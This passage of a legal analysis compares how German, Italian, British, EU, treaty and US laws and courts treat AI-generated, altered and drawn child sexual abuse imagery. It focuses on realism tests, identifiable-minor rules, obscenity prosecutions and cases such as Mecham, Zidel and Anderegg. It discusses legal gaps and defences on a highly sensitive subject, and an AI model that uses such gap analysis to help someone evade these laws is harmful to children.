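The last rule matters less than it seems to, because a person who generates a realistic image and keeps it is guilty of possession. For children aged 14 to 17, however, section 184c punishes possession only if the image shows a real event. It is therefore lawful in Germany to keep a photorealistic image of a non-existent 15-year-old, but not one of a non-existent 12-year-old. Police and juries already find it hard to judge a real teenager's age from a photograph. An invented person has no true age, so which rule applies depends entirely on how old the person looks.

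Article 600-quater.1 of Italy's Criminal Code, added in 2006, covers "virtual images" that meet two conditions. They must be made using images of people under 18, or parts of such images, and their quality must make unreal situations appear real. Because of the first condition, a court can ask how old the person in the source image was. The penalty is a third lower than for a recording.

The Italian wording suited a time when making a realistic fake required pieces of a real photograph. A generative model is trained on millions of pictures but doesn't paste any of them into its output, so it is unclear whether that output is made "using" images of minors. The same question arises under the American defence, but in Italy the burden of proof is on the prosecution. Italian judges have not always kept to the realism condition either. In 2017 the Court of Cassation applied the article to comic-style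 images.

| | Who judges | What the image must resemble | How apparent age is decided | Is it a defence that no child exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law, branch B | An ordinary person viewing it | A depiction of an actual minor and an actual act | What that viewer would conclude | Yes, if the defendant proves it |
| United Kingdom | Jury or magistrates | A photograph | Predominant impression | No |
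| Directive 2011/93 | Left to national courts | Not stated | Not stated | No, but states may exempt private use |
| Germany, possession | An average observer | An event that could have happened | Impression of a child under 14 | No |
| Italy | Trial court | A real situation | Age of the child in the source picture | In effect, if no picture of a minor was used |

### From "realistic" to "existing" in the treaties

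Treaty drafters have gradually dropped the realism test. Article 9 of the Cybercrime Convention, signed in Budapest in 2001, covers three kinds of material: images of real minors, images of people who appear to be minors, and "realistic images representing a minor". States may opt out of covering the last two.

The definition in article 20 of the 2007 Lanzarote Convention covers any material that visually depicts a child in real or simulated sexual conduct. The term "realistic images" appears only in the opt-out for material showing children who do not exist, alongside "simulated representations".

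Article 14 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, contains no realism test. Its definition covers visual material that "represents" a person under 18, but governments may limit their offences to material showing "an existing person". A country that uses this option has a rule close to Japan's. A country with a realism test punishes more than this permitted minimum but less than the full definition covers.

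### The recast EU directive

The European Commission's *Directive on combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* (2024), a proposal to replace the EU's 2011 law, keeps the word "realistic" but expands "realistic images" to "realistic images, reproductions or representations". The Council of the European Union's *Draft Directive on combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* (2024), the negotiating position of the national governments, retains the explanation that the extra words could make the definition "sufficiently technology-neutral" to cover deepfakes and whatever comes after them.

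AI images probably did not need the new words, since a photorealistic picture from a generator is a realistic image on any reading. The addition matters more for things that are not pictures. In a footnote to their draft, the governments promise to clarify how the words apply to child-like dolls and robots. The wording is also slightly ambiguous grammatically. If "realistic" describes only "images", then any "representation" of a child would count, including a crude drawing, and the realism test would disappear. The explanatory text refers to images "indistinguishable from real images", so "realistic" probably describes both words.

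The governments justified the ban with research that, in their words, shows that viewing abuse material is "often the first step towards hands-on abuse", whether the abuse in it is real or merely realistic. Surprisingly, they did not mention the difficulty of proving that a child is real. Their argument is the encouragement theory, on which the evidence is disputed. It also fits badly with a realism test, because if viewing leads to abuse, it is not obvious why a detailed drawing should be exempt.

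Negotiators disagreed more sharply about private use. The 2011 directive let governments exempt a person who made realistic images and kept them for himself, provided he had not used material showing a real child or a person who looked like one, and there was no risk of the images spreading. The Commission proposed to delete this exemption. The governments restored it without the condition about spreading, which made their version looser than the old law at a time when generators had made private production easy. The remaining condition could still have kept many AI images outside the exemption if a model trained on such material counts as having "used" it, and few people who run a generator at home could say what it was trained on.

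Parliament adopted its own position on 17 June 2025 by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions (European Parliament, *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*). The two sides agreed on several definitions in March 2026. An EU official then expected AI-generated content to become a specific offence, according to Agence Europe's *Reform of CSAM directive takes shape at end of third interinstitutional negotiations*. The two sides reached a deal on the whole directive on 22 June 2026, with updated definitions and higher maximum penalties, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

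The exemption seems to be gone. ECPAT, a children's rights network, reports in *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead* that the new definition clearly covers AI-generated content, "including when produced for personal use". ECPAT had campaigned for the change and is describing a political agreement, so the enacted wording will be a better guide. ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child-protection groups, was still waiting for the final text when it welcomed the deal. The agreement also creates offences for AI systems built or adapted to generate abuse imagery, as the IWF (2026), a British charity that finds and removes such imagery, had wanted.

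The responsible parliamentary committee approved the agreement on 4 November 2026. Later that month the directive still awaited formal adoption by Parliament and the Council, according to *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, from the automated legislation tracker BILL. Once it is adopted, member states will have three years to change their laws, the Law Society of Ireland reports in *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Until then the 2011 definition and its exemption remain the EU minimum, and member states may set stricter rules.

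### American states

As of August 2025, the campaign group Enough Abuse counted 45 states with laws against AI-generated or computer-edited abuse imagery. These states do not all agree on what to ban. Four types of ban are common, and some states combine them.

- **Federal wording.** South Dakota's 2024 law covers a computer-made individual "indistinguishable from an actual minor".
- **A fictitious child who looks real.** Florida's 2024 law applies to an image of a fictitious person whom a reasonable person would regard as a real person under 18.
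- **A recognisable child.** Washington State added fabricated depictions of an identifiable minor to its existing offences in 2024.
- **Obscenity.** Texas in 2025 banned obscene material that appears to depict a child, whether it is an image of an actual child, a cartoon or the output of an AI system.

Florida has the purest realism test of the four, and the one hardest to reconcile with the 2002 ruling. The federal Act starts from the possibility that the child is real and lets the defendant prove otherwise. Florida's offence concerns images of people who do not exist, so proof that an image is synthetic helps the prosecution. The Florida law would therefore make a very good test case for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider its ruling. Texas legislators took the safer course of targeting obscene material, which has no constitutional protection.

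### How the tests sort the five cases

For Germany the table assumes a child under 14, and the American column leaves obscenity law aside.

| Case | US federal | United Kingdom | Directive 2011/93 | Germany, possession | Germany, public distribution | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: convincing alteration | Yes, under branch C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, lower penalty |
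| C: crude alteration | Probably, under branch C | Arguable since 2008 | Arguable | No | Yes, lower penalty | No |
| D: photorealistic, no real child | Yes, unless the defendant proves it synthetic | Yes | Yes, private use may be exempt | Yes | Yes | Only if made from images of minors |
| E: drawing, no real child | No | No, though a separate offence covers some drawings | No | No | Yes, lower penalty | Unsettled |

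In Case D, these laws depart from the view that only harm to a real child counts. British law punishes the image outright, while American law presumes that a child was involved until the defendant shows otherwise. The American approach is fairer to someone who can prove his innocence. Under the British approach, people can at least know in advance that the image is illegal, because its legality doesn't depend on records they may not have.

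Italy's exclusion of some case D images looks like a historical accident. Its legislators assumed that making a realistic image required using a picture of a real child at some stage, which was reasonable in 2006.

Case C shows a different weakness. Nobody would mistake a crude alteration for a recording, so it doesn't hinder investigators, and a law concerned only with proof has no reason to ban it. But the child in the picture is real, and her classmates know who she is. Where these countries protect her, they mostly do so through rules added to the realism test: branch C in the United States, the rule on derived images in Britain, and the wider ban on public distribution in Germany.

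## The view that the harm lies in using a recognisable child

A law that treats the use of a child's likeness as the injury can directly protect a child whose picture has been crudely altered. On this view, placing a real, recognisable child in a sexual scene injures her, even if nobody abused her to make the picture.

Supporters explain the injury in two ways. Most judges say the picture can damage the child's reputation and distress her for years. *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (2025), a student note in the *Alabama Law Review*, argues instead that turning a child into an object of sexual gratification violates her dignity, whether or not she ever finds out. Both explanations find harm when a picture is passed around a school, but only the dignity argument finds it when the picture never leaves its maker's computer.

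### Who counts as an identifiable minor

Branch C of the US federal definition, which covers altered images, applies only if the picture appears to show an "identifiable minor". The person must have been under 18 when someone created or altered the picture, or the maker must have used an image of the person as a minor. The person must also be recognisable "as an actual person" by face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark.

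Prosecutors do not have to prove who the child is. A man who makes an image using a photograph of a stranger's child from a website can therefore be guilty even if nobody traces the family. An adult can also count as an identifiable minor if the maker used a picture of her as a child.

### Courts that treat altered images like recordings

Murphy (2005), writing for the Eighth Circuit in *United States of America v. Dale Robert Bach*, upheld Bach's conviction for receiving a picture that combined one boy's face with another boy's body. The court reasoned that the picture created a lasting record of an identifiable boy who seemed to be engaged in sexual activity, and that every display victimised him again. Later judges have had to follow or distinguish this decision. But the body also belonged to a real child, so the case did not settle whether the same reasoning applies when the body is an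 adult's.

John Hotaling put the faces of six girls on sexual images of adults. He took one girl's photographs from a computer he was repairing for her family, and the rest from pictures that his daughters and their friends had taken. There was no evidence that he had shared the images, and he argued that they merely recorded his fantasies. In *US v. Hotaling*, Judge Restani (2011) wrote for the Second Circuit that the test is whether an image "implicates the interests of an actual minor". The court upheld Hotaling's sentence of 78 months in prison.

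Her opinion rests partly on unusual facts. Hotaling had formatted some of the pictures as web pages and labelled them with a web address and the girls' real first names. Restani described them as "primed for entry into the distribution chain". Her conclusion covers all sexually explicit images that use real children's faces, but the evidence that Hotaling had prepared some for distribution made it easier to reach.

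Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer, worked as an expert witness for people accused of possessing abuse imagery. To show that they might not have known whether a picture was real, he altered stock photographs of two girls, aged five and six, and displayed the before and after versions in court. He had no sexual motive, but the girls' families sued. Judge Sutton (2012), in *Doe et al. v. Boland*, upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl, the minimum under federal law, without proof of actual loss.

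Boland objected that a picture harms a child only if she learns of it. According to *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by Verrilli, Delery and colleagues, the trial judge had already rejected this because nothing in the statute required the girls to know about the pictures. Sutton added that the same objection would protect people who secretly collect recordings. He also suggested that the pictures would haunt the girls even if they never saw them, which is plausible if a girl knows the picture exists but hard to accept if she doesn't.

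Sutton compared the injury to defamation, but the comparison fits poorly because defamation depends on an audience that could take a false claim as fact, and Boland told everyone in the courtroom that the pictures were fake. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel has criticised courts' reasoning about deepfakes of adults on related grounds. The award is easier to defend on the ground of dignity, since Boland used pictures of two small children as courtroom exhibits when, as Sutton pointed out, he could have made his point with pictures of adults.

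### Protected speech that the state may still punish

*United States v. Stevens*, a 2010 Supreme Court case about videos of cruelty to animals, makes these decisions harder to defend. The justices refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for the videos. They distinguished *Ferber* as a "special case" because the market for recordings was intrinsically related to the abuse of children. If that link is the whole reason recordings lack protection, an altered image made from a picture of adults should be protected, because no child was abused to make it. Restani and Sutton both ruled after *Stevens* but did not address this argument.

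The Eighth Circuit accepted this argument in Anderson's case. Using a false name on Facebook, Anderson had sent his eleven-year-old half-sister a sexual picture of two adults with her face on the woman's body. Judge Colloton (2014), in *United States of America v. Jeffrey A. Anderson*, held that *Bach* did not settle the matter, because the picture in that case recorded the abuse of the second boy, and declined to treat Anderson's picture as unprotected.

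Anderson still lost, and his ten-year sentence stood. The government may restrict protected speech if the restriction passes strict scrutiny, which means that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn to serve it. Colloton found a compelling interest in sparing the girl psychological harm. She suffered directly from the picture itself, whereas the harms of wholly synthetic images in the 2002 ruling had depended on crimes that somebody might commit later. The restriction was narrowly drawn because nothing less than forbidding Anderson to send the picture would have protected her.

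In *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr*, Judge Costa (2020) reached the opposite conclusion, holding for the Fifth Circuit that the First Amendment does not protect altered images of identifiable children at all. A technician in Texas had found altered images on Mecham's computer, and police later recovered more than 30,000 files that used the faces of his four granddaughters. Mecham said he wanted revenge on his family for cutting off contact. He had emailed some videos to the eldest girl, but prosecutors charged him only with possession.

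Costa gave two reasons for not following Colloton. First, the Supreme Court had cited children's reputations and emotional health in its rulings on abuse imagery from 1982 to 2002, and a lower court should not treat one paragraph in *Stevens*, a case about animals, as overruling them. Second, reading *Stevens* so broadly would undermine the long-standing federal ban on lascivious pictures of a child's body made without any sexual abuse, which courts have used against a man who hid a camera in a bathroom.

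The first reason is sound as a rule for lower courts, but it leaves open what the Supreme Court should do. The second is less convincing. A hidden camera records a real child's body and an intrusion on her privacy, while an altered image made with an adult's body records neither. So the Supreme Court could protect the altered image and still allow the state to punish the man who used the hidden camera.

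People sometimes cite the Ninth Circuit as a fourth appeals court on Costa's side. Stephen Shoemaker, convicted in California of duplicating and possessing abuse imagery, asked the federal courts to overturn his state conviction. The Ninth Circuit's *Shoemaker v. Taylor* decided only that no clearly established Supreme Court law protects altered images, which was enough to defeat a challenge of this kind. The headline of Willamette Law Online's *Shoemaker v. Taylor* (2013), a case summary, presents the result more broadly, as a ruling that such images are not protected speech. The judges sympathised with the government's view, and wrote that children in such images "are violated by being falsely portrayed as engaging in sexual activity".

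Although all these defendants lost, the disagreement matters, most of all for possession. If altered images are a form of abuse imagery outside the First Amendment, *Osborne* seems to let the state punish anyone who keeps one. If they are protected speech, the state has to justify punishing each kind of conduct, and it is much easier to justify punishing someone for sending a picture to the child than for keeping it. Pfefferkorn reads the federal statute as not covering simple possession of altered images, but courts convicted both Hotaling and Mecham of possession. Even Costa left open whether a person who only keeps such a picture at home could claim the privacy right from *Stanley*, because Mecham had not raised the question. The Supreme Court declined to hear Mecham's appeal later in 2020.

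The judges also disagree about how closely an altered image resembles a recording for sentencing. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence when material portrays sadistic or violent conduct. Costa held that this increase requires pain at the time the image was made, so the granddaughters' later distress did not count, although it had been serious enough to remove constitutional protection. His court sent the case back with a recommended range of 63 to 78 months instead of 97 to 121.

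### Pictures that nobody else was meant to see

Marshall Zidel photographed children at a summer camp in New Hampshire. In July 2005 he gave the camp director three discs, one of which held pictures that combined girls' faces with adult bodies in sexual scenes. He told police that the pictures were his "personal fantasy". A trial court convicted him on nine counts of possession, and the state's highest court reversed the convictions.

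Justice Duggan (2008), in *State v. Zidel*, accepted that distributing the pictures might hurt the girls. He thought possession alone caused "no demonstrable harm" because they had not taken part and did not know. Any injury depended on later distribution, and under the 2002 ruling the state may not ban speech because it makes a future crime more likely. He limited the decision to private possession of pictures with adult bodies.

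This is the best judicial statement of the case against the theory, and it exposes the weak point in an argument from reputation, which is that a picture nobody else sees cannot change what anybody thinks of the child. But privately held pictures do not always stay private. Duggan wrote that in a case of private possession only the possessor sees the images, yet the director had seen Zidel's because Zidel handed them to him, presumably by mistake. Hotaling had arranged his files for a website, and Mecham took his computer to a repair shop. A legislature could reasonably conclude that other people often see such pictures, although Duggan's rule would not let it punish possession on that ground alone.

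Justice Hicks dissented. The Sun Journal (2008) quotes him as saying that a child "need not actually engage in the sexual activity depicted" to be a victim of sexual exploitation. Federal judges later tried to distinguish the majority's decision. Restani pointed to Hotaling's labels and formatting, while Sutton said that New Hampshire's law had a narrower purpose than the federal one because the state aimed only to protect children used in sexual performances. Sutton's distinction is only partly right. Duggan relied on the state's declared purpose, but he also found that possession caused no harm, and a broader declaration would not change that finding.

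New Hampshire legislators responded within the year with a 2008 amendment, which took effect in January 2009. An earlier version of the statute from the New Hampshire General Court shows that the amendment added altered images of an "identifiable child", in terms close to the federal definition. The possession offence also covers these images. The state therefore prohibits conduct that the First Amendment protects, according to its highest court, and a new defendant could ask the courts to decide whether the statute or the ruling prevails.

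In *People v. Gerber* (2011), a California appeals court reached a similar result by interpreting a statute. A father had used his daughter's face in altered images. According to *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation*, the court held that state law covered only material in which a child had engaged in actual sexual conduct. A Florida court read its state's statute the same way that year, whereas an Alabama court had applied a law that did not expressly mention altered images to a man who possessed them. Florida's legislature then partly reversed its court's decision. Unlike Duggan's ruling, a decision on what a statute means leaves legislators free to pass a broader law.

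### Whether the theory needs realism

Anderson objected that his picture plainly showed an adult's body. Colloton replied that a child can suffer from such a picture "regardless of the image's verisimilitude". Colloton's reply fits the theory, because classmates can shame a girl with a picture even if none of them believes it is real.

Realism does add to the harm, and Sutton drew on this point when he said that Boland's demonstration, if it worked, helped to prove the injury. The added harm is a good reason for a heavier sentence when the image is realistic, but a poor reason for leaving crude pictures out of the offence.

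The law's wording is less clear than the theory. Branch C covers a picture modified "to appear that" an identifiable minor is engaging in sexual conduct. A defendant could argue that a clumsy collage does not make anything "appear" to have happened. The Florida court took roughly that approach when it remarked that no reasonable viewer would believe the pictures before it. The Alabama note found little or no case law that reads "appears" as requiring a believable image, and Pfefferkorn thinks branch C applies whether or not the picture is photorealistic. Congress could remove the doubt by replacing "to appear that" with "to depict".

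If the image need not be realistic, the theory could extend to drawings. Branch C begins with "any visual depiction", and the federal exclusion for drawings and cartoons applies only to the word "indistinguishable" in branch B. A sexual caricature of a named schoolgirl might therefore fall under branch C, and it would injure her in the way the theory describes.

That breadth restricts free speech. A woman making explicit art about her own childhood abuse might work from a photograph of herself at nine, which makes her an identifiable minor under the definition. Sutton thought altered images were "never necessary to achieve an artistic goal", because an artist could use an adult or an invented child instead, but an invented child would not serve this woman's purpose. Prosecutors would probably leave her alone, but a law that relies on their restraint is broader than its theory requires, since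 nobody else has used her likeness.

### Hard instances

If a picture draws on several children and the resulting face resembles none of them, nobody is recognisable "as an actual person" and branch C does not apply. One child's birthmark might be enough to bring the picture back within it. The argument from reputation supports this limit well, because a child whom nobody can recognise loses no standing. The argument from dignity supports it less well, since the maker used every one of the children. On that reasoning, it might also cover pictures from a generative model trained on photographs of children, including children whose abuse others had recorded. The requirement that someone be recognisable keeps the theory from covering almost every synthetic image.

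An adult made to look younger falls outside the definition if the maker used only pictures of her as an adult. If the maker had used her school photograph, branch C would apply, even though the finished picture might look the same. This distinction makes more sense as a rule about which photographs people may use than as a way to protect her from present embarrassment. When only adult pictures are used, her complaint resembles that of any adult in a sexual deepfake.

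Chance resemblance has become a more practical problem because a generator can produce any number of faces, and some will look like real children. If such a picture reaches the child's school, she suffers as much as if somebody had copied her photograph. Read literally, the definition might cover her, since it is enough that she was a minor at the time and is recognisable. But the maker did not use her, and "created … to appear that an identifiable minor" suggests that he must have meant to show a real child. In the cases where courts upheld convictions, the maker had always started from a real child's photograph. It would be unfair to convict a man over a likeness he knew nothing about, particularly as he could not defend himself under branch C by proving that no real child was involved. If he learns of the resemblance and then sends the picture to her classmates, the case against him is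 much stronger.

The child may also be someone only the offender knows, or a stranger even to him. David Cobb, a former teacher in New Hampshire, used faces from clothing catalogues, and the Sun Journal reports that he lost several appeals. The argument from reputation is weakest for a child like this. The Alabama note concedes that a prosecution could even create the injury, because the picture goes before a jury and the child may learn of it. The argument from dignity applies easily. A voyeur is likewise usually thought to wrong the person he watches even if she never notices him, although he sees something private, whereas the maker of an altered image invents it.

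Generators make this last case harder to prove because they can produce photorealistic faces that belong to no real person. When every photographic face belonged to somebody, a jury could conclude from the picture alone that it showed an actual person, so excusing prosecutors from naming the child carried little risk. Now, unless investigators find the source photograph or the child, a defendant can say that the face is invented, and the rule about identity gives the jury no way to decide whether he is right.

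### Pupils who alter pictures of classmates

In October 2023, AI-generated sexual images of girls as young as 14, made by another student, circulated at Westfield High School in New Jersey. "Nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, have since made such experiences common enough to appear in surveys.

Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in eight knew someone who had been targeted, and about one in 17 said they had been targeted themselves. UNICEF estimated in February 2026, from surveys in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. Neither organisation's figures are limited to pictures made by classmates. Both miss children who never found out, so the true totals could be higher.

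Prosecutors have used different kinds of law. WIRED reported in 2024 that police in Miami had arrested two boys, aged 13 and 14, under a Florida law against sharing altered sexual images without consent. The Associated Press reported that prosecutors in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, charged two teenage boys in December 2024 with offences including sexual abuse of children and possession of child pornography, over pictures of about 60 girls. Federal law can also apply, and Pfefferkorn considers teenage girls in pornographic deepfakes to be identifiable minors under branch C. But federal offences require a link to interstate commerce, which a collage printed and kept in one state might lack.

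A fake nude can also fall outside the definition of abuse imagery. Branch C requires sexually explicit conduct, and a picture of a naked child meets that requirement only if it is a "lascivious exhibition" of particular parts of the body. A picture edited only to remove a girl's clothes may not qualify, even though it humiliates her.

New Hampshire has tried to close this gap. The state's current law, set out in the New Hampshire General Court's *Child Sexual Abuse Images*, has since January 2026 made it an offence to create an intimate picture of an identifiable child. The picture need only show nudity, and the child may be identifiable from the picture itself or from information displayed with it, such as a caption. But the maker must have acted for "prurient purposes", which the law defines as sexual gratification or arousal from viewing the picture. A boy who made one to bully a girl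 in his class could deny that purpose. On this view of the harm, there is no reason to excuse him, because the girl's injury does not depend on why he did it.

The theory fits school cases best. The audience knows the child, so recognition is certain and realism matters little. The penalties are least suited to these cases, however, because legislators wrote them for adult collectors. New Hampshire's new offence is a felony, and the person who made the image may be no older than the girl it shows.

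### The five test cases

The table separates the two explanations of the injury and compares them with branch C and with Duggan's rule on private possession. It does not cover obscenity law.

| Case | Injury to reputation and feelings | Violation of dignity | US federal, branch C | Private possession under *Zidel* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recording | Yes, if others can recognise the child | Yes | Branch A applies instead | Yes |
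| B: convincing alteration | Yes, once others see it or the child learns of it | Yes | Yes | No |
| C: crude alteration | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Probably | No |
| D: photorealistic, no real child | No | No | No, unless it resembles a real child | No |
| E: drawing, no real child | No | No | No | No |

Cases B and C get the same answer under either explanation, which no realism test achieves. The theory does not cover case D because there is no one to recognise. Anyone who thinks wholly synthetic images do no harm of their own will count this as an advantage, since the law then gives offenders a reason not to use real children's photographs.

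Case A shows why no legislature could rely on recognition alone. If a recording hides the child's face, an argument from reputation would hardly apply, even though someone abused the child to make it.

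## The obscenity route in the United States

An image that shows nobody recognisable falls outside branch C of the federal definition, and a defendant who can prove that no real child took part has a defence under branch B. Federal prosecutors can still charge such an image as obscenity. Obscene material has no free-speech protection even if the people in it are invented, so this charge does not require proof that a child exists.

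The 2002 ruling still allowed Congress to ban synthetic abuse imagery that was obscene. The majority had objected that the 1996 Act reached beyond obscenity and ignored the *Miller* test, so Congress wrote a new offence around that test in the PROTECT Act the following year. Federal law already punished trafficking in obscenity across state lines (an adult-film producer challenged those statutes in *United States v. Stagliano*). The new offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, also covers simple possession and carries the penalties set by the law on abuse recordings.

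### The *Miller* test

The Supreme Court set out the test in *Miller v. California* in 1973. Material is obscene only if it meets all three parts:

1. An average person applying the community's current standards would say that the work, as a whole, appeals to a "prurient interest".
2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and the applicable law specifically defines that conduct.
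3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Judge D.P. Marshall explained these terms to an Arkansas jury in 2023, in instructions that the defence lawyers Hall and Carpenter (2026) reproduce in *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. He defined a prurient interest as "a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex, or excretion". He defined community standards as what the adults of the community as a whole accept, rather than merely tolerate, and told jurors to put their own tastes aside.

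An image is prurient if the average person would recognise it as an appeal to a morbid interest, even if that person does not share the interest. Sexual images of children can therefore be prurient even though most people find them repellent.

Community standards do not apply to the serious-value part of the obscenity test. Jurors must ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, so a novel does not lose its protection because local people dislike it. Judges can also overturn a jury's finding of obscenity. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the film *Carnal Knowledge* was not obscene, despite the jury's verdict.

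The requirement to consider the work as a whole protects novels and films, where an explicit scene may belong to a serious story. It gives much less protection to a single generated picture, which usually is not part of a larger work.

### Depictions "of any kind"

Section 1466A, as set out in govinfo's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, applies to a visual depiction "of any kind" and expressly includes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Branch B of the abuse imagery definition excludes all four. Section 1466A also does not require that the minor "actually exist", so a defendant cannot avoid liability under it by proving that the picture is synthetic.

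Subsection (a) punishes anyone who knowingly produces, distributes or receives the material, or possesses it with intent to distribute. Subsection (b) punishes simple possession. Prosecutors can use either of two paragraphs in each subsection. Under paragraph (1), the picture must depict a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and be obscene. Under paragraph (2), it must appear to show a minor in one of several listed acts and lack serious value, but jurors do not have to find it prurient or patently offensive.

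Every charge also requires a connection with interstate or foreign commerce. This is easy to show, because it is enough that someone made the picture using materials that had crossed a state line, as a computer usually has. A person charged with simple possession has a defence if he had fewer than three such pictures and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

### Prosecutions over drawings

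The early cases concerned Japanese cartoons and comics, which clearly involved no real children. In *United States v. Whorley*, decided by a Virginia trial court in 2005, the defendant was charged over cartoons and 20 obscene emails. He argued that a ban on receiving obscene material from the internet for private viewing violated his right to privacy. The trial judge disagreed, and in 2008 the Fourth Circuit upheld Whorley's convictions. It reasoned that *Stanley*, the 1969 ruling on private possession, did not stop the government from regulating the channels of commerce.

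Christopher Handley, a comics collector in Iowa, ordered seven manga books from Japan, and customs officers intercepted the package in May 2006. Prosecutors charged him with receiving and possessing obscene depictions of minors. His lawyers objected that a character in a drawing has no age, so neither a reader nor a jury could tell whether it was a minor. Gritzner (2008), in *United States v. Handley*, answered that the law defines a minor as someone under 18, and that the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt deals with close cases. This is a fair answer to the claim that the law is too vague to be valid, but an artist who draws youthful adults still cannot know how old a jury will think they are.

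Gritzner upheld paragraph (1) in both subsections because it covers only obscene material. He struck down paragraph (2) in both because it left out two of the three parts of the *Miller* test. Prosecutors had argued that the acts it lists are so extreme that any depiction of them would be obscene. The U.S. Department of Justice (2008) told the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, that it would not appeal. The prosecution could continue under paragraph (1), and an appeal risked a worse precedent from a higher court. The Department said it would keep defending paragraph (2), which is still in the federal code.

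Handley pleaded guilty, so no jury applied the test to his books. Judge Gritzner sentenced him in February 2010 to six months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

David Buie was charged with simple possession. According to Midpage's *United States v. David Buie* (2019), library staff found printed images in July 2017 and traced them to his library card, and his probation officer then found similar colour drawings in his home. Buie argued that the possession offence was invalid on its face because it covered too much protected speech. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument because the offence is limited to obscene pictures. Such a challenge concerns the law's whole range of applications, so the decision did not settle whether the state may punish a particular person for what he keeps at home.

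Eddie Seaton, a police officer in Little Rock, had three anime images on his home computer. A forensic search also recovered about 300 deleted images of real abuse. Marshall told the jury that, to convict, the children in the deleted images had to be real, but those in the drawings did not. The jury convicted Seaton of receiving the drawings and possessing the other images, and he received a total of 84 months in prison for both offences.

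The Eighth Circuit affirmed the convictions in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), a short unpublished opinion. Seaton had relied on the 2002 ruling, but the judges pointed out that the Act in that case did not require images to be obscene. They held that a reasonable jury could find the three drawings obscene.

Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. They argued that a "minor" must be a person, meaning a human being, and that Congress had intended only to spare prosecutors from proving a real child's name and age. This is hard to reconcile with a statute that says the minor need not exist. Their better argument was that almost any jury will find a sexual depiction of a child obscene under the *Miller* test, so prosecutors can now use obscenity law against images that the 2002 ruling protected.

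The lawyers also tried to distinguish drawings from AI images, and conceded that the government may have an interest in prosecuting images indistinguishable from recordings. This was a sensible defense for Seaton, but it does not help anyone charged over photorealistic images.

Solicitor General Sauer (2026), in *Waiver*, waived the government's right to respond to the petition on 27 March 2026. The Supreme Court normally asks for a response before it agrees to hear a case, so a waiver usually means that the government thinks review is unlikely. In August, two federal appeals judges were still asking the Court for guidance on the subject.

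### The Anderegg case

The case before those judges concerned photorealistic images. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated abuse imagery to a minor's account. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. They found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of which allegedly showed child sexual abuse, according to The Independent.

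Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene depictions of minors, distributing them, transferring such material to a child under 16, and possessing it. They conceded that the images do not depict an actual child and that nobody can link them to one. Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and the Seventh Circuit unanimously affirmed the dismissal on 25 August 2026. LAW.co reproduces the opinion.

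The ruling depends on *Stanley v. Georgia*. Police had found three reels of obscene film in Stanley's home, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that the state "has no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house," what to read or watch.

Prosecutors tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that Anderegg's computer and software had moved in interstate commerce, much as Gritzner had reasoned in Handley's case. Judge Lee, writing for the Seventh Circuit, replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The commerce requirement gives Congress the power to legislate but does not describe what Anderegg did wrong. Prosecutors had also admitted at the hearing that the possession charge rested solely on his having the images at home.

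They then argued that *Stanley* protects only obscenity involving adults, citing a sentence in *Williams* that refers to "obscene material involving adults". Lee read that sentence as contrasting such material with recordings of real children. He wrote that *Stanley* depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

That left the question of whether the government had a strong enough reason to override the right, as it does for recordings under *Osborne*. It offered four:

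- Offenders may use the images to groom children. Lee accepted that abusers use obscene images in this way, and that realistic ones may be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games Kennedy had mentioned. He still applied Kennedy's rule that the state may not ban speech because it makes a later crime more likely.
- The images may make abuse seem normal. Prosecutors brought no new evidence of this, and Lee found the research inconclusive.
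- A ban would shrink the market for recordings. Lee repeated the 2002 answer that cheap substitutes should drive recordings out.
- Prosecutors can no longer easily prove that a child is real, and police may waste time looking for children who do not exist. Lee considered this identical to the argument about proof that the Supreme Court had already rejected.

The last answer is the least secure, because the 2002 ruling concerned images that were not obscene. It is illegal to sell, send or import obscene images, and only the privacy of the home protects a person who keeps them. The Supreme Court could decide that a weaker justification is enough to override this narrower right. An appeals court had good reason to leave that decision to the Supreme Court.

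Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. Lee recalled the warnings of O'Connor and Thomas and suggested that the day they foresaw "may have arrived". Lee cited evidence of the burden on investigators and the risk that offenders will pass off real recordings as computer-made, but did not cite failed prosecutions, the evidence Thomas had asked for.

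The concurrence raised an argument that prosecutors had not. Researchers found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset for training image generators, so demand for synthetic images might increase demand for recordings to train on, which would bring the case closer to *Osborne*. But this argument concerns the people who build models, and someone who runs a finished model at home may create no demand for recordings. The judges acknowledged that the record contained too little evidence to settle such questions.

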